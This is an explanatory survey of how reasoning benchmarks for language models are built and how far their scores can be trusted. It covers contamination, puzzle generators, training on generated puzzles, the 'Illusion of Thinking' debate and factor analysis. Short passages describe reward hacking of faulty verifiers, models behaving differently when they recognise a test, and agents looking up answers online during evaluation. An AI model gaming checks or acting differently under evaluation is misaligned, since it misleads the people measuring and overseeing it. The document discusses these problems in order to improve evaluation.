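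Familiarity with a seed task can lower a score as well as raise it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and rewrote each to make the answer obvious. The models solved 64% to 94% of the originals and did much worse on the trivial versions. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered riddles and similar-looking questions that contained no trick. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the riddles, but also in 49.7% of the plain questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually distinguished the two, so this weakness is not inherent to language models.

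Source documents are easier to renew. A model may answer a new question about a textbook chapter from memory if it read the chapter in training. OKBench avoids this by using the previous day's news, which the model cannot have read in training.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues tested how well models solve problems when the template is familiar but the numbers are new. They wrote programs that vary the numbers in 115 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 115 from the programming site LeetCode, much as GSM-Symbolic does for grade-school problems. GPT-4o's accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 83.5% to 76.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 92.5%.

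Memorised answers could explain these drops, but the new numbers may also make the problems harder. In one original problem, a right triangle has short sides of 10 and 24, so the long side is 26. In the new version, the short sides are 16 and 10, so the long side is the square root of 356. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty by hand and found no significant rise in calculation errors. However, GPT-4o's accuracy fell more on the LeetCode problems, from 61.7% to 50.1%. Hong and colleagues had reworded these as mathematics problems and thought models were unlikely to have been trained on them in that form, so memorised answers are a less convincing explanation for that drop.

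### Endless instances of one problem

Whether procedural generation prevents memorization depends on how many different instances the generator can produce. Stojanovski and colleagues write that it "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. However, the six-player version of Find the Impostors, from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has only 50 possible hidden strings. If the generator replaced the benchmark's 30 items with 30 distinct strings chosen at random from those 50, about 18 would be repeats (30 × 30/50).

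The rules stay the same even when the string is new to the model, so a model that has learned a good method for choosing its questions can use that method on every string, including those in the larger versions of the game.

A generator can produce too many problems to memorise, yet a single method may solve them all. There are about 10²⁴ liar puzzles with eight people, but checking all 256 assignments of truth-tellers and liars solves every one. The number of instances is therefore a measure of how hard the answers are to memorise, not of how many kinds of reasoning the puzzles require.

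### What training on generated puzzles does to scores

Developers can also use a generator with a verifier to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many puzzles, the verifier marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *TRON* (2026) lists REASONING GYM, RLVE, Enigmata and SynLogic among the systems that provide puzzles for this purpose. *SynLogic* (2025) covers 35 tasks, many of them puzzles from earlier work. A benchmark builder who picks a popular puzzle is therefore likely to pick one that some models have been trained on.

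Four studies show how far the effects of such practice extend. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on generated logic puzzles about whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, used games in which the player must discover hidden rules for drawing a path across a grid. Stojanovski and colleagues used the mathematics tasks in REASONING GYM, and Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used four types of logic puzzle.

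| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Meel | New puzzles from the same set | 14.1% | 97.2% |
| Sun and Meel | Other puzzle types (Enigmata) | 33.9% | 59.9% |
| Sun and Meel | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Ning and colleagues | Games with new rules, efficiency score | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, Llama 3B | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen 3B | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
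| Maniparambil and colleagues | Hard olympiad problems, best of 32 attempts | 16% | 36% |

The jump from 14.1% to 97.2% overstates what the model learned about logic. Before training, the grader could read an answer in fewer than 20% of the model's responses, so more than 70% of the readable answers must have been correct (14.1/20). Sun and Meel also taught the model to call logic solvers, so its final score partly reflects skill at translating constraints into code. On AIME 2025, the gain was four correct answers out of 240.

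Ning and colleagues test more cleanly whether training carries over to new problems, because none of their 17 test games shares its rules with the training games. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 122 of 1,700 levels after training, up from 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of discovery, including one on deciphering codes. These gains are small, and a 9-billion-parameter model given the same training did not improve.

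Within REASONING GYM, skills sometimes carried over between quite different tasks. Training a small Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, but training on algebra slightly lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles. Results on outside tests were less impressive. Llama and Qwen each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error of either score.

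Qwen's gain of 9.7 points on MATH stands out, and one possible cause is contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved on a 500-problem subset of MATH even when training rewarded its answers at random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve problems it had memorised.

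That explanation may not apply to the smaller Qwen model in REASONING GYM. Wu and colleagues did not test it, and a 7-billion-parameter version, instruction-tuned like the smaller model, gained little from such training. Hong and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen and Llama models on MATH problems with new numbers. Qwen's accuracy fell by 15.0 points and Llama's by 13.7, so Qwen did not depend much more than Llama on the original numbers.

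Maniparambil and colleagues used no mathematics problems in their puzzle training, although the model had learned mathematics earlier. Of the 20-point gain, 7 points came from imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions, 6 from ordinary reinforcement learning, and 7 from a bonus for unusual correct solutions, so each step accounts for only six or seven problems out of 100. After imitating the puzzle solutions, the model checked its work about four times per mathematics problem, which it had hardly done before, and this is some evidence of how the training helped.

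### Learned reasoning or preparation for the test?

A gain is better evidence of learned reasoning if it persists when the rules change. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proposes studying this with artificial tasks that a model can solve by several recognisable strategies. Researchers can see which strategy the training favours and whether it still works on problems unlike those in training. Ning and colleagues cite HardcoreLogic, a set of unusual variants of familiar puzzles, on which models did much worse than on the standard versions.

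New instances from the same generator are a poor test because they share its faults. Xu and colleagues found two sign errors in Enigmata's program for the fifteen puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. As a result, 3,070 of its 6,024 boards had no solution, although the program treated them as solvable. A model that always answered "no solution" would earn about half the marks. In two arithmetic games, the verifier accepted operations that the rules forbade. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding such tricks, which would work just as well on new puzzles.

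Preparing for a test can also teach a real skill. A model that learns to eliminate possibilities systematically in Find the Impostors has learned to reason about that game. The problem is taking its score as evidence that it would reason equally well about a game it has not practised.

### Dated and regularly renewed tests

Another way to avoid contamination is to use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveBench, launched in 2024, regularly replaces questions with new ones based on recent material such as mathematics competitions and news articles. Evaluators can then count only the questions dated after the model's training cut-off.

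Wu and colleagues' results show why it matters whether a benchmark is newer than the model. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH subset, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. It completed none of the problems in the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model.

A competition problem from this year may closely resemble one from ten years ago, so a recent problem does not always test a new idea. Replacing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 70% on the spring edition and a later model scores 60% on the autumn edition, the autumn questions may be harder. Running both models on the autumn edition solves this, as long as the questions are newer than both models.

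Some builders also keep the test private. Ning and colleagues published their training and validation games but not their 17 test games, which they can replace by running the generator again. However, outsiders cannot check private items for faults.

### Does rewriting old items remove contamination?

Writing a new test is expensive, so some builders reword an old one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this on ten models and five benchmarks. They first screened the models for signs of contamination, then contaminated them on purpose by training them on the benchmarks. This allowed them to measure two things:

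Fidelity = 1 − share of items on which the clean model's result changes when the item is rewritten

Resistance = 1 − share of rewritten items on which the model's result changes after contamination

Here a "result" is whether a model answers an item correctly. Results need to be compared item by item because averages can hide changes. If a clean model solves only the first two of five items and a contaminated model solves only the last two, both score 40%, but rewriting the items has not restored the clean model's results.

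These are some of the scores for MMLU, with mild contamination:

| Version | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Several kinds of rewording combined | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| New questions about how the concepts relate | 0.67 | 0.97 |

No method for rewording questions gave significantly higher resistance to contamination than unchanged items on all five benchmarks. Having a model write new questions based on the old ones raised resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried it, but the result was in effect a different test. Heavy rewording can also invalidate the original answer, as happened when one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States.

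*Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that repeated rewriting lowered accuracy on leaked questions to the level of unleaked ones. But in the item-by-item test, the same method raised resistance on MMLU only from 0.88 to 0.90. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that leave the questions unchanged and try to suppress memorised answers as the model responds. Evaluators need a reliable way to measure whether these methods reveal the model's real ability.

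The effect of rewriting also depends on what the model learned from the leaked items. Translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.71 to 0.97 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, but made no difference on GSM8K. The models may have memorised the invented facts in English and been unable to retrieve them in Chinese, whereas practice on mathematics problems may have changed how they solved such problems in either language. The resistance score includes every changed result, so it cannot separate memorised answers from a change in skill.

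### Detecting contamination

Wu and colleagues test whether a model can recite a problem by giving it the first part and checking whether it completes the rest exactly. This test gives few false alarms if the model sees little enough of the problem. The 2025 AIME and the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench contain 130 problems that are newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed none exactly. Given 80%, it completed ten (8%), presumably because the endings were easy to guess.

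The test's sensitivity is harder to establish. A model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question, and outsiders seldom know which problems were in the training data.

Sun and colleagues screened 14 models with three other methods and kept the ten that passed every check on every benchmark:

- **Min-K% Prob** looks at the words in a text that the model finds least predictable. If even these are fairly predictable, the model may have seen the text.
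- **The sharded rank comparison test** checks whether the model finds a benchmark's questions more predictable in their published order than in a random order.
- **TS-Guessing** hides part of a test item, such as one of the wrong options, and asks the model to fill it in.

Using several detection methods makes a contaminated model less likely to pass but a clean one more likely to fail. If a method has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model on each benchmark, it has about a 23% chance of flagging that model at least once across five benchmarks, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers could measure how much contamination each method misses by testing it on deliberately contaminated models, like those of Sun and colleagues.

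Checking whether a model can recite test puzzles or recognise their published order cannot reveal that it trained on the generator, because the test puzzles are new to it and have no published order. Another method is to alter the puzzles. Xie and colleagues take a logic puzzle about who is lying and replace one statement, or part of one. A model that solves the original but fails an equally difficult altered version has probably memorised the original. To find out whether a model depends on practice with a particular generator, evaluators would also have to change the rules, then check that the new version is no harder for people or for models that have not trained on that generator.

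An AI agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Generating new problems stops it from finding the exact item, but it may still find the solution to a seed task. Most of the games in MTR-Bench come from Codeforces, where people publish and discuss solutions, so an agent could look up a game's winning strategy even if the hidden string is new. Cutting off internet access prevents this. If the task requires searching the web, evaluators can record the pages the agent visits and exclude any run in which it opened a solution.

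### When familiarity is harmless

One reply is that familiarity does no harm if the score is supposed to measure a trained skill. Learner drivers practise the manoeuvres in the driving test, sometimes on the same roads, and people don't regard this as cheating, because the test is meant to show that they can perform those manoeuvres. Similarly, a company that needs a model to draw up staff rotas may be happy for it to have practised on a million generated rotas, as long as the real ones are similar.

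This defends a narrow claim well, but it does not support the broader claim that a model reasons well, which is how people often read a reasoning benchmark's score. Ning and colleagues compare benchmarks by what their builders keep out of training, which largely determines which claim a score can support.

| Kept out of training | Example | What a high score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual instances | Enigmata | The model can solve new instances of puzzles it has practised |
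| Whole games | lmgame-Bench | The model can play games it has not practised |
| Rules | Witness | The model can cope with rules it has not practised |

These separations apply only to training that the researchers control. Ning and colleagues note that the models' earlier training may have included some of the classic rules, since the rules come from a published video game.

Benchmark builders should disclose the seed tasks and source documents, the generator's publication date, and how many distinct items it can produce at each difficulty level. Only a model's developer can disclose whether the model was trained on problems from that generator or a similar one. If it was, the developer should also report a score on puzzles with different rules. For the model trained by Sun and Meel, that means reporting the 59.9% on other puzzle types alongside the 97.2%.

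## Do the scores measure reasoning or something else?

Benchmark scores can reflect things other than reasoning, even if every item is sound, every grade is correct and no model has seen the items before. A model that reasons well can still score badly because it breaks the answer format, runs out of space or loses track of a long text. Guessing or using a shortcut can also give a high score to a model that reasons badly.

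### Format, length and guessing

Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. They recommend testing this ability separately and letting models retry. TurnBench allows retries, but MTR-Bench's invalid rate is not a separate test of formatting.

*Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KUMO, a generated game in which several of these effects can occur. The model receives a list of possible answers, such as 12 diseases, and a guidebook that explains which test results rule out which diseases. It orders tests one at a time, reads the results and then names the disease. Some small models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, often wrote long, irrelevant replies that the software could not read. These models could not play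 the game, so their low scores do not show whether they could have worked out the disease.

The hard version of the game also involves more text. Among the models that could play, easy games averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and hard games about 16,000. A drop in score between the two could therefore come from harder reasoning or from having more text to keep track of. Adding irrelevant text to the easy games would help separate these explanations.

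Guessing matters more in the easy version, which has only four possible answers. If a model works out a share r of the games and guesses among k answers in the rest, its expected score is

score = r + (1 − r)/k

A model that solves half the games and guesses at random on the rest would score 62.5% with four possible answers and about 54% with 12, even though it reasoned equally well in both versions.

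### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a much larger dispute about what puzzle scores measure. It tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that a program can enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
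|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers that can only move forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
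| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written working, and DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its working, with DeepSeek's V3, which does not. These models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

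On small puzzles, the models that didn't write out their reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity.

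### The objection about output length

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse resulted mainly from how the models were tested. One objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks but about 82,000 for 13, more than the models could write. Some models also stopped early on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

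Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight or nine disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before reaching it. A model that stops to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In a *BeyondBench* case study, a small Qwen model similarly made an illegal move at move 23 of a 127-move puzzle.

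Another possible explanation is that small slips add up. Lawsen notes that if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens right with probability pᵀ. The same formula works for moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

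If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, because the shortest solution grows from 31 moves to 255. A graph of these scores would appear to show a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

However, a constant error rate does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but with ten disks it often made its first error around move 100. An error rate of about 1% per move would explain the ten-disk result, but the model would then fail about a quarter of the five-disk puzzles. Its error rate seems to have risen with puzzle size.

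Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the model's output caused the collapse. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, and the collapse still occurred. R1 failed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts and failed at nine.

### How the simulator scored impossible puzzles

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. In the original experiment, these puzzles had six or more actor–agent pairs and a boat for three people, which can't get more than five pairs across. The simulator accepted a list of moves only if it followed the rules and brought everyone across, so every model scored zero on these puzzles.

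The simulator applied its rules correctly, but it could not record that a puzzle was unsolvable, so even a model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would have scored zero. On a graph of accuracy against puzzle size, the zeros from these puzzles looked like the final stage of a collapse in reasoning.

A solver program could have caught the mistake before any model was tested on the puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible arrangements of the people and the boat for n pairs. For six pairs that is 8,192, which a program can search completely in a moment.

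In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They explained that larger river crossings need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem. They argued that the main finding stands because most models already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

Lawsen found a less serious mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than finding any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent effort on minimizing moves, which did not affect its score.

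### What later experiments found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still struggled once there were about eight disks, so the length of the answers could not have been the only problem. This method does not rule out accumulated slips, though, because one wrong move anywhere still spoils the whole solution. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often went back and forth without making progress.

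Gemini did much better on river crossings that had a solution. It solved an easy puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present as a large problem solved. The boat's size makes the puzzle easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work.

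Gemini also had little trouble with the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models in the Apple study failed. Their failure therefore reflected the particular models tested, not a limit on reasoning models in general.

The finding about the Tower of Hanoi is better supported. Several reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably write out a long sequence of simple moves, even when they had the method and enough space. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Shojaee and colleagues compare letting a model write a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integrating by hand. Lawsen argues that a correct program shows the model understands the solution, and that listing thousands of moves tests something closer to typing.

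A benchmark can measure both by asking for the program and the moves separately. It could also record where the first error occurred and whether the model stopped early or declared the puzzle impossible. The Apple study gave all of these outcomes an accuracy score of zero.

### Changing details that should not matter

Another way to test for shortcuts is to change a detail that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the problem. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

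*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models. The analysis accounted for some templates being harder than others and for 50 versions of one question not being 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may also have been affected, because a real drop of a few points would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions.

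The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question containing 8 and 20 has a γ of about 2.2, and one containing 80 and 200 has a γ of about 4.2. When the analysis took γ into account, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those models may have understood the new problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

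Different models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. All 20 models are small and now old, but the same confounds can affect a test of any model.

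In the experiment described in the previous section, Hong and colleagues also tested stronger models on problems with new numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97.4% of the original MATH problems and 92.5% of the new versions. Each problem had five new versions, and o3-mini got all five right for 82.6% of the problems. If its errors had been random, that share would have been about 68% (0.925⁵). Its errors were therefore concentrated in particular problems, which occasional slips would not explain.

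They also counted the problems where a model solved the original but at most one of the five new versions. The ten highest-ranked models each had between six and ten such problems out of 115, although their accuracy on the new versions ranged from 80% to 93%. Memorisation is an obvious explanation, but if these were mostly the same problems across models, the new versions may have been faulty, for example because the answer key required a particular rounding. Comparing the lists of problems would help to show which explanation is right.

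The riddle experiment from the previous section was a similar test, and it misled many newer models.

A model could also recognise a benchmark item as a test and behave differently than it would with a user. Generated puzzles are easy to recognise because they have fixed wording and no practical purpose. The prompts in *The Illusion of Thinking*, for example, ask the model to solve a puzzle. Changing names and numbers cannot reveal this effect, because the new version still looks like an exam question. To detect it, evaluators would need to present the same problem in two forms, such as a logic puzzle and a manager's request for a staff rota, with the same constraints and solution. They would need several such pairs, because a difference on one pair could mean only that the model is more familiar with rotas.

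### Are the types of reasoning separate abilities?

Many benchmarks divide their tasks into types of reasoning. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines reasoning as deductive if every step and the final answer necessarily follow from what came before. Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from examples, and abductive reasoning means inferring the most plausible explanation of an observation. For example, someone who knows that it is raining and that rain always wets the road can deduce that the road is wet. Someone who sees a wet road and concludes that it has rained is using abduction. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

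The label often describes a task's story better than the reasoning the task requires. Diagnosing a disease is a standard example of abduction, but in KUMO the test results rule out every disease except one, so the answer follows by deduction. The player also has to plan which tests to order. The same problem arose with the label "inductive" for Find the Impostors. The Tower of Hanoi is labeled "planning", but Lawsen points out that each move takes almost no thought, because a fixed rule determines it. Some questions need two types of reasoning at once, such as the generated questions in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), which require both induction and abduction.

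Average scores for each type of reasoning do not settle whether the types are separate abilities. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models did better on abductive questions, where the best scored 87.7%, than on deductive ones, where scores ranged from 72.6% to 78.2%. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite with different questions and models. Either result could arise because the questions for one type were harder. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, notes that few experiments test the same models on different types under the same conditions.

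Correlations between test scores across many models are more informative. If the types of reasoning are separate abilities, the tests should have discriminant validity, meaning that scores on deductive tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on inductive tests.

### What factor analysis shows

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such patterns. It treats each score as the result of a few underlying abilities, called factors, plus something specific to the test. With two factors, the score of model i on test j is

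xᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + eᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ₁ and fᵢ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, the loadings λⱼ₁ and λⱼ₂ show how much the test depends on each, and eᵢⱼ is the part specific to that test, including random error.

Suppose one general ability accounts for everything that two deductive and two inductive tests share. If each test has a loading of 0.9 on that ability, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). If deduction and induction are instead separate abilities that correlate at 0.6, two tests of the same kind will still correlate at 0.81, but a deductive and an inductive test will correlate at only about 0.49 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9).

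Existing benchmarks look much more like the first case. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of July 2026. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the standard tests again supported only one factor.

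One dominant factor can appear even when the tests require different abilities. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Language models' scores may likewise rise together because developers make newer and larger models better at many things at once. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

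*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports factor analyses of model scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and partly tracked the number of parameters in the model. Another analysis included model size and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. It found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Most of the change came from allowing for the levelling off, because the same adjustment without model size gave almost the same three factors.

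One of the 19 tasks, "Web of lies", is a puzzle about who is telling the truth, much like the generated puzzles about Ada, Ben and Cleo. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with those on a task about sports, whereas scores on two tasks about recalling objects from lists had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. The low correlation could mean that the liar puzzle requires a distinct ability, or that most of the models were guessing. Each question has only two possible answers, so models that guessed would score about 50%, and their scores would differ mainly by chance.

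To show that deduction and induction are separate abilities, researchers would need scores from many models on several tests of each, preferably in different formats. Scores on tests of the same ability would have to correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities, even after accounting for model size and release date. Training experiments could add stronger evidence. If training on many kinds of deduction improved performance on new deductive tasks but not inductive ones, and training on induction did the reverse, the results would be hard to explain with a single general ability.

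### Do scores on generated puzzles predict other scores?

Lin and colleagues argue that KUMO is a reliable measure of reasoning because its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. To build the games, a language model proposes settings, possible answers and tests. A solver then chooses tests and results that together rule out every wrong answer. Another model writes the guidebook and checks it for mistakes. The main measure is the share of games in which the player names the right answer. A second measure compares the number of actions with the best possible strategy:

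relative action count = (actions taken − optimal actions) / optimal actions

A player who takes six actions when four would do has a relative action count of 0.5.

Lin and colleagues tested 23 models on KUMO in five settings, with 50 games per setting at each difficulty level and five attempts at each game. Some correlations between KUMO scores and scores on other benchmarks exceeded 0.9, and the correlations were higher for the hard games than for the easy ones. KUMO scores correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro and the reasoning part of LiveBench than with scores on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts.

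These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The average of 0.79 in Zhu's data shows that almost any two benchmarks correlate strongly when the models range from weak to strong, and KUMO's 23 models range from small ones with 3 billion parameters to some of the best of early 2025. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.78 to 0.96, so it may be no higher than that average. The high correlation with MMLU-Pro also casts doubt on the claim that KUMO isolates reasoning, because MMLU-Pro depends heavily on academic knowledge, which KUMO's guidebook is supposed to make unnecessary. Differences in the models' general ability would explain both correlations.

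A high score in one KUMO setting may not predict the score in another, even though the rules are the same. Lin and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on perfect solutions to games in part of the medical setting. The models then did well on similar medical games but badly in the other settings, and close to random in the fantasy one. Lin and colleagues present this result as proof that developers cannot easily train for the benchmark.

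Hong and colleagues found a similar case in models they had not specially trained. Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4 had almost the same accuracy on the new versions of MATH problems, 72.7% and 72.0%. On the generated problems based on LeetCode, they scored 37.9% and 54.8%, a gap that their MATH scores did not predict.

A better test of prediction is whether a benchmark improves a forecast that already uses the models' general strength. Zhu ran this test on the 12 leaderboard benchmarks, but not on KUMO. For the 96 model configurations with complete scores, Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other 11, using either a single general factor or three factors. On the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or roughly 4% of the variance in the scores. The improvement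 appeared with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but methods based on decision trees did better with the single factor.

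## Do automated benchmarks agree with human-made tests and human grading?

Some automated benchmarks rank models in almost the same order as established human-made tests. The agreement is least certain for models of similar strength, which are usually the ones people want to compare. The human-made tests also contain many errors, so producing the same ranking does not prove that an automated benchmark is good.

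### Generated versions of established tests

Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench, their pipeline for writing questions from documents, to produce new versions of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. This cost less than $15 in total. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 ranked in the same order on the new and original versions when their scores were averaged over the seven subjects.

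| Model | Original MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

These averages come from the published scores for each subject. Shashidhar and colleagues print averages that do not match those scores and would rank Qwen2.5 7B second on the generated version instead of fourth.

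The models' order on the generated version is also uncertain. Only about half a point separates second place from fourth, and each average has a standard error of nearly one point, so another set of questions from the same pipeline could easily rearrange those three models. On the original test, almost six points separate them.

Scores on the generated and original questions agree less well within single subjects. On the generated astronomy questions, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B both scored 71.8%, but on the originals the larger model led by 20 points. There were only about 70 generated astronomy questions, so chance may explain part of the difference. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38. It is low largely because some subjects became harder and others easier, which matters little for ranking models.

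Seven of the eight models scored between 80% and 92% on the original social science questions and between 46% and 52% on the ones YourBench generated. The generated questions may be harder, but wrong or ambiguous answer keys could also lower the scores. The people who rated YourBench's questions for validity saw questions written from other documents, not these.

Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison for BenchMaker, which writes questions from a description of the ability to test. They gave 21 models the generated questions and three human-made tests, then calculated the correlation between the scores. They did the same for questions from a model given only a simple prompt.

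| Human-made test | Correlation with simple prompt | Correlation with BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.867 | 0.969 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.654 | 0.931 |

BenchMaker does better on all three, but the middle column shows that it takes little effort to reach a correlation above 0.8 with two of these tests. A correlation of 0.969 is therefore less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

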